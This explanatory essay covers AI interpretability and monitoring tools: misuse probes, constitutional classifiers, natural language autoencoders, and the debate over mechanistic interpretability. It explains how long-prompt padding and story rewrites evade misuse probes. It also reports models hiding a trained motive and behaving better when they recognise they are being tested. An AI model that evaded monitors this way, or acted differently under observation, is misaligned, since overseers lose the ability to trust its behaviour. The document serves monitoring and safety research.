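Steerling lists the concepts behind an answer but can't show how the model worked the answer out. The tools that companies use to inspect ordinary models have much the same limitation. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built probes that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic's auditors also use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in plain English. Neither tool traces a computation step by step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). These graphs come much closer to tracing the computation, but a person needs hours to understand one.

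| Tool | What the user gets | Cost | How to check it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one property that someone has named | A few thousand operations per token | Try it on new labelled examples | How the model computed the property, and whether it uses it |
| SAE | A list of active features, which still need labels | Training a dictionary for each layer, and memory to run it | Measure the reconstruction error, or steer with a feature | How the features combine, and anything the dictionary misses |
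| Attribution graph | A diagram of the features that led to one answer | Hours of an expert's time per prompt | Change a feature and see whether the answer changes | Most of the computation, and what happens on other prompts |
| NLA | A few short paragraphs about one activation | Training two language models, then about 500 tokens of text per activation | Compare its claims with the prompt, or use another method | Which part of the activation led to the description, and how the model produced it |

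A probe needs the fewest resources of the four but explains the least. It is also the easiest to test, because whoever trains it has already decided what it should detect.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A company could have a second language model check every request, but this might double its computing costs. A probe adds almost nothing to those costs, because it uses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway.

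The simplest version scores each token and takes the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $w$ is the direction the probe has learned. Averaging can make the probe miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a request for malware takes up 20 tokens that score 5 each, while every other token scores −0.5. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.6, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. If the attacker adds harmless code until the prompt is 10,000 tokens long, the average falls to −0.49 and the probe no longer flags it.

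Some of Google's test prompts were close to a million tokens long, and the simple probe missed nearly every attack in them. Taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average solves this problem but causes another, since a harmless prompt of that length is likely to contain a few tokens that score highly by accident. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. In the example, a single stray token with a score of 5 would raise its window's average only to 0.05, while ten harmful tokens in a row would average 5. (The real probe also learns to give some tokens in the window more weight than others.)

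| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long coding prompts | Attacks disguised as stories, missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
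| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The ten-token probe, trained only on short prompts, was roughly as accurate overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8 per cent of requests for which the probe's output was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

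The overall errors look small partly because Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is sensible for a product whose users are almost all harmless. But the probe missed more than two fifths of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and the researchers say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has since put misuse probes based on these findings into public versions of Gemini.

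None of the improvements required knowing what the probe's direction represents. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, for part of the design work. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between an ordinary attention probe and the best possible result. The later programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers found hard to understand. So a leading interpretability team improved its most widely used tool the way builders improve models, by trying designs and keeping the ones that scored best.

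### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic uses probes in a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one language model check the user's prompt and another check the answer. It required 23 per cent more computation and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. It was also vulnerable to attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful when read alone.

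Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this weakness with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which cost about 50 per cent more than the old pair. They then cut the cost in two stages:

1. A cheaper model screened everything and sent about 10 per cent of exchanges to the expensive one. Together with a newer classifier model and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper.
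2. A linear probe replaced the cheaper model, and a second probe shared the final decision with a separate classifier. The whole system now cost less than a fortieth as much as the classifier that had read every exchange.

In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. People then spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The probes improved accuracy as well as saving compute, because they caught some things the separate classifier missed. Cunningham and colleagues also average the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one odd token can't get a harmless exchange flagged.

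These results are much better than those interpretability methods have achieved in design or training. They also meet the standard Stephen Casper set in 2023, because the probes compete directly with other ways of doing the same job. The companies gave up any explanation of why a probe fires. If a probe depends on an accidental clue in its training data, they can find out only by testing it on inputs that lack the clue, as Google's team did with long prompts.

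### Describing activations in words

A probe can't report anything that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026 partly to deal with this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

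$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

The researchers measure how well this works by comparing the reconstruction's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose that $h$ is (0.6, 0.8), the average activation is (0.8, 0.6) and the reconstruction is (0.7, 0.7). The squared errors are 0.08 for the average and 0.02 for the reconstruction, so the description captures $1 - 0.02/0.08 = 75$ per cent of what makes this activation different from the average. Anthropic's finished NLAs captured 60 to 80 per cent.

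An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, which brings the score to 30 or 40 per cent. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

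One of the paper's examples is a couplet about someone who sees a carrot and has "to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the next one, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the results to the model's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Still, this shows that the description had captured something that affected what the model wrote.

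### When a fluent description is wrong

The training objective rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not they are true. In the rabbit example, the NLA wrongly described the prompt as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Given a passage on Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

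The two copies could also have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also found that broad claims about a text's subject were more often true than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They use these rules when reading NLAs, but they worked them out from claims about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading the prompt. A claim that the model suspects a trap can't be checked against any text, and nobody knows whether the same rules apply to it.

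The verbaliser is a language model, so it might describe something plausible that isn't in the activation. A linear probe is too simple to do this. But an NLA, unlike an activation oracle, isn't given a question that could suggest an answer. If an activation oracle is asked whether a model represents the user as Russian, it may answer yes because that sounds plausible. It is somewhat better evidence if an NLA mentions Russian without being asked.

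Descriptions also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. At 500 tokens per activation, a full description of a 10,000-token conversation would be 5 million tokens long, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

An NLA also describes one point in the network and leaves out the computation that led to it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would describe the change between an earlier layer and a later one, but this is an early attempt.

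### What the auditors found

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the foreign language long before the model began to write in it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the auditors to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An engineer might have found these examples by searching for mismatched languages, but this is still one of the few published cases in which reading a model's activations led people to a fault in a leading model's training.

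In another test, the auditors asked Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, since features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. The auditors used the easy tool to form a hypothesis and the more mechanistic one to check it, which makes sense because it limits expert work to cases where someone already has a specific question.

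Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises a test, since it may behave better when it does. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of such recognition in 16 per cent of a set of tests for destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

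These percentages are useful for comparisons but not as measures of what a model believes. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. If each description had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so by mistake, about 5 per cent of responses would count. The better evidence is that, as expected, the figures fell, or at least did not rise, when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested.

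Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden motive was known to the researchers. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models favour, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reasons. AI agents had to discover this motive. Without access to the training data, they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

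Despite this improvement, the agents with NLAs still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so the result also depended on the layer. When the agents could search the pre-training documents that had taught the model about these preferences, the search alone worked well and adding an NLA did not help. A laboratory has its own training data, so an NLA is most useful to it when nobody knows what to search for.

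### Why reading spread before design

A company can add a probe or an NLA to its testing without changing how it trains the model. If a probe flags too many harmless requests, engineers can raise its threshold the same day, whereas if a new kind of layer fails, they may have wasted a training run. Experts can also test a probe in advance by labeling a few thousand requests and counting its mistakes, but testing a design change based on a circuit requires training more models.

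Interpretability also has weaker competition in monitoring models than in building them. The simple way to monitor a model is to read what it writes, and this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Builders can still compare designs by training small models and measuring the loss, and nothing suggests that this has become less reliable.

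Nanda gave another example in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in Anthropic's safety tests because it had detected that they were tests. Researchers made a steering vector from two prompts, one about being tested and the other about talking to a real user, and used it to steer the model away from the idea of a test so that they could measure its behaviour again. Nanda pointed out that this very simple method had worked where attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing, and that nobody could have studied the problem a year earlier, when models were less capable.

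### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 1 December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on them with experiments. In the talk, Nanda said that the team learned little in early 2024, when it was trying to improve SAEs by their own measures, and much more once it asked what SAEs could do. He said they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worked less well than probes and steering vectors when people already knew which concept they wanted.

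Nanda still allows researchers to follow their curiosity, but only for a limited time. They explore a promising setting for about two weeks, then look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they change their approach or subject. On this view, theory will be useful if researchers keep testing it against practical tasks, and partial understanding will often be enough.

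Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. For years its main aim had been to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that turn activations into text have been more tractable, and Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on them, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, so it evidently expects some theory to be useful, but at a higher level than individual components.

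In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If a short explanation captured everything the model does, they argue, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. A short explanation that leaves out unusual cases would be of little use for safety, because those cases are often the dangerous ones.

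Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field's record supports them. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott predict that explaining models from their smallest parts upwards will not work, and they want less money spent on it. They prefer representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, which has a lot in common with the probes and steering vectors that Nanda recommends.

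The argument about compression is strong against explaining a whole model but much weaker against explaining one skill, since a single sentence about induction heads helped people design H3. Descriptions of single neurons may also prove more reliable than its proponents expected if Cammarata is right, though opinions differ on how much his essay changes. An observer quoted in *I Can See Everything*, on thezvi, noticed that the most excited reactions came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while researchers in the field called it fine.

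David Bau, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on ROME, defends curiosity-driven research. The usual argument for it is that nobody can tell in advance which findings will prove useful, or when or where, so a field that funds only work with a visible application will miss some of the best ones. Geva and colleagues' 2021 account of MLP layers as a memory is a good example. It might have failed a two-week check, but it later led to methods for editing facts. The benefit was modest, though, because ordinary fine-tuning now does better when there are many facts to edit.

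The position is hard to test because a lack of applications so far never counts against it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's prediction is easier to disprove, because it would take only one design or training method that came from a mechanistic finding and beat the usual alternatives in a leading model. The successes of 2026 don't settle the matter, because probes and NLAs read whole activations and don't explain a model from its parts. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could run the decisive experiments on their own models, but both teams now prioritize other work.
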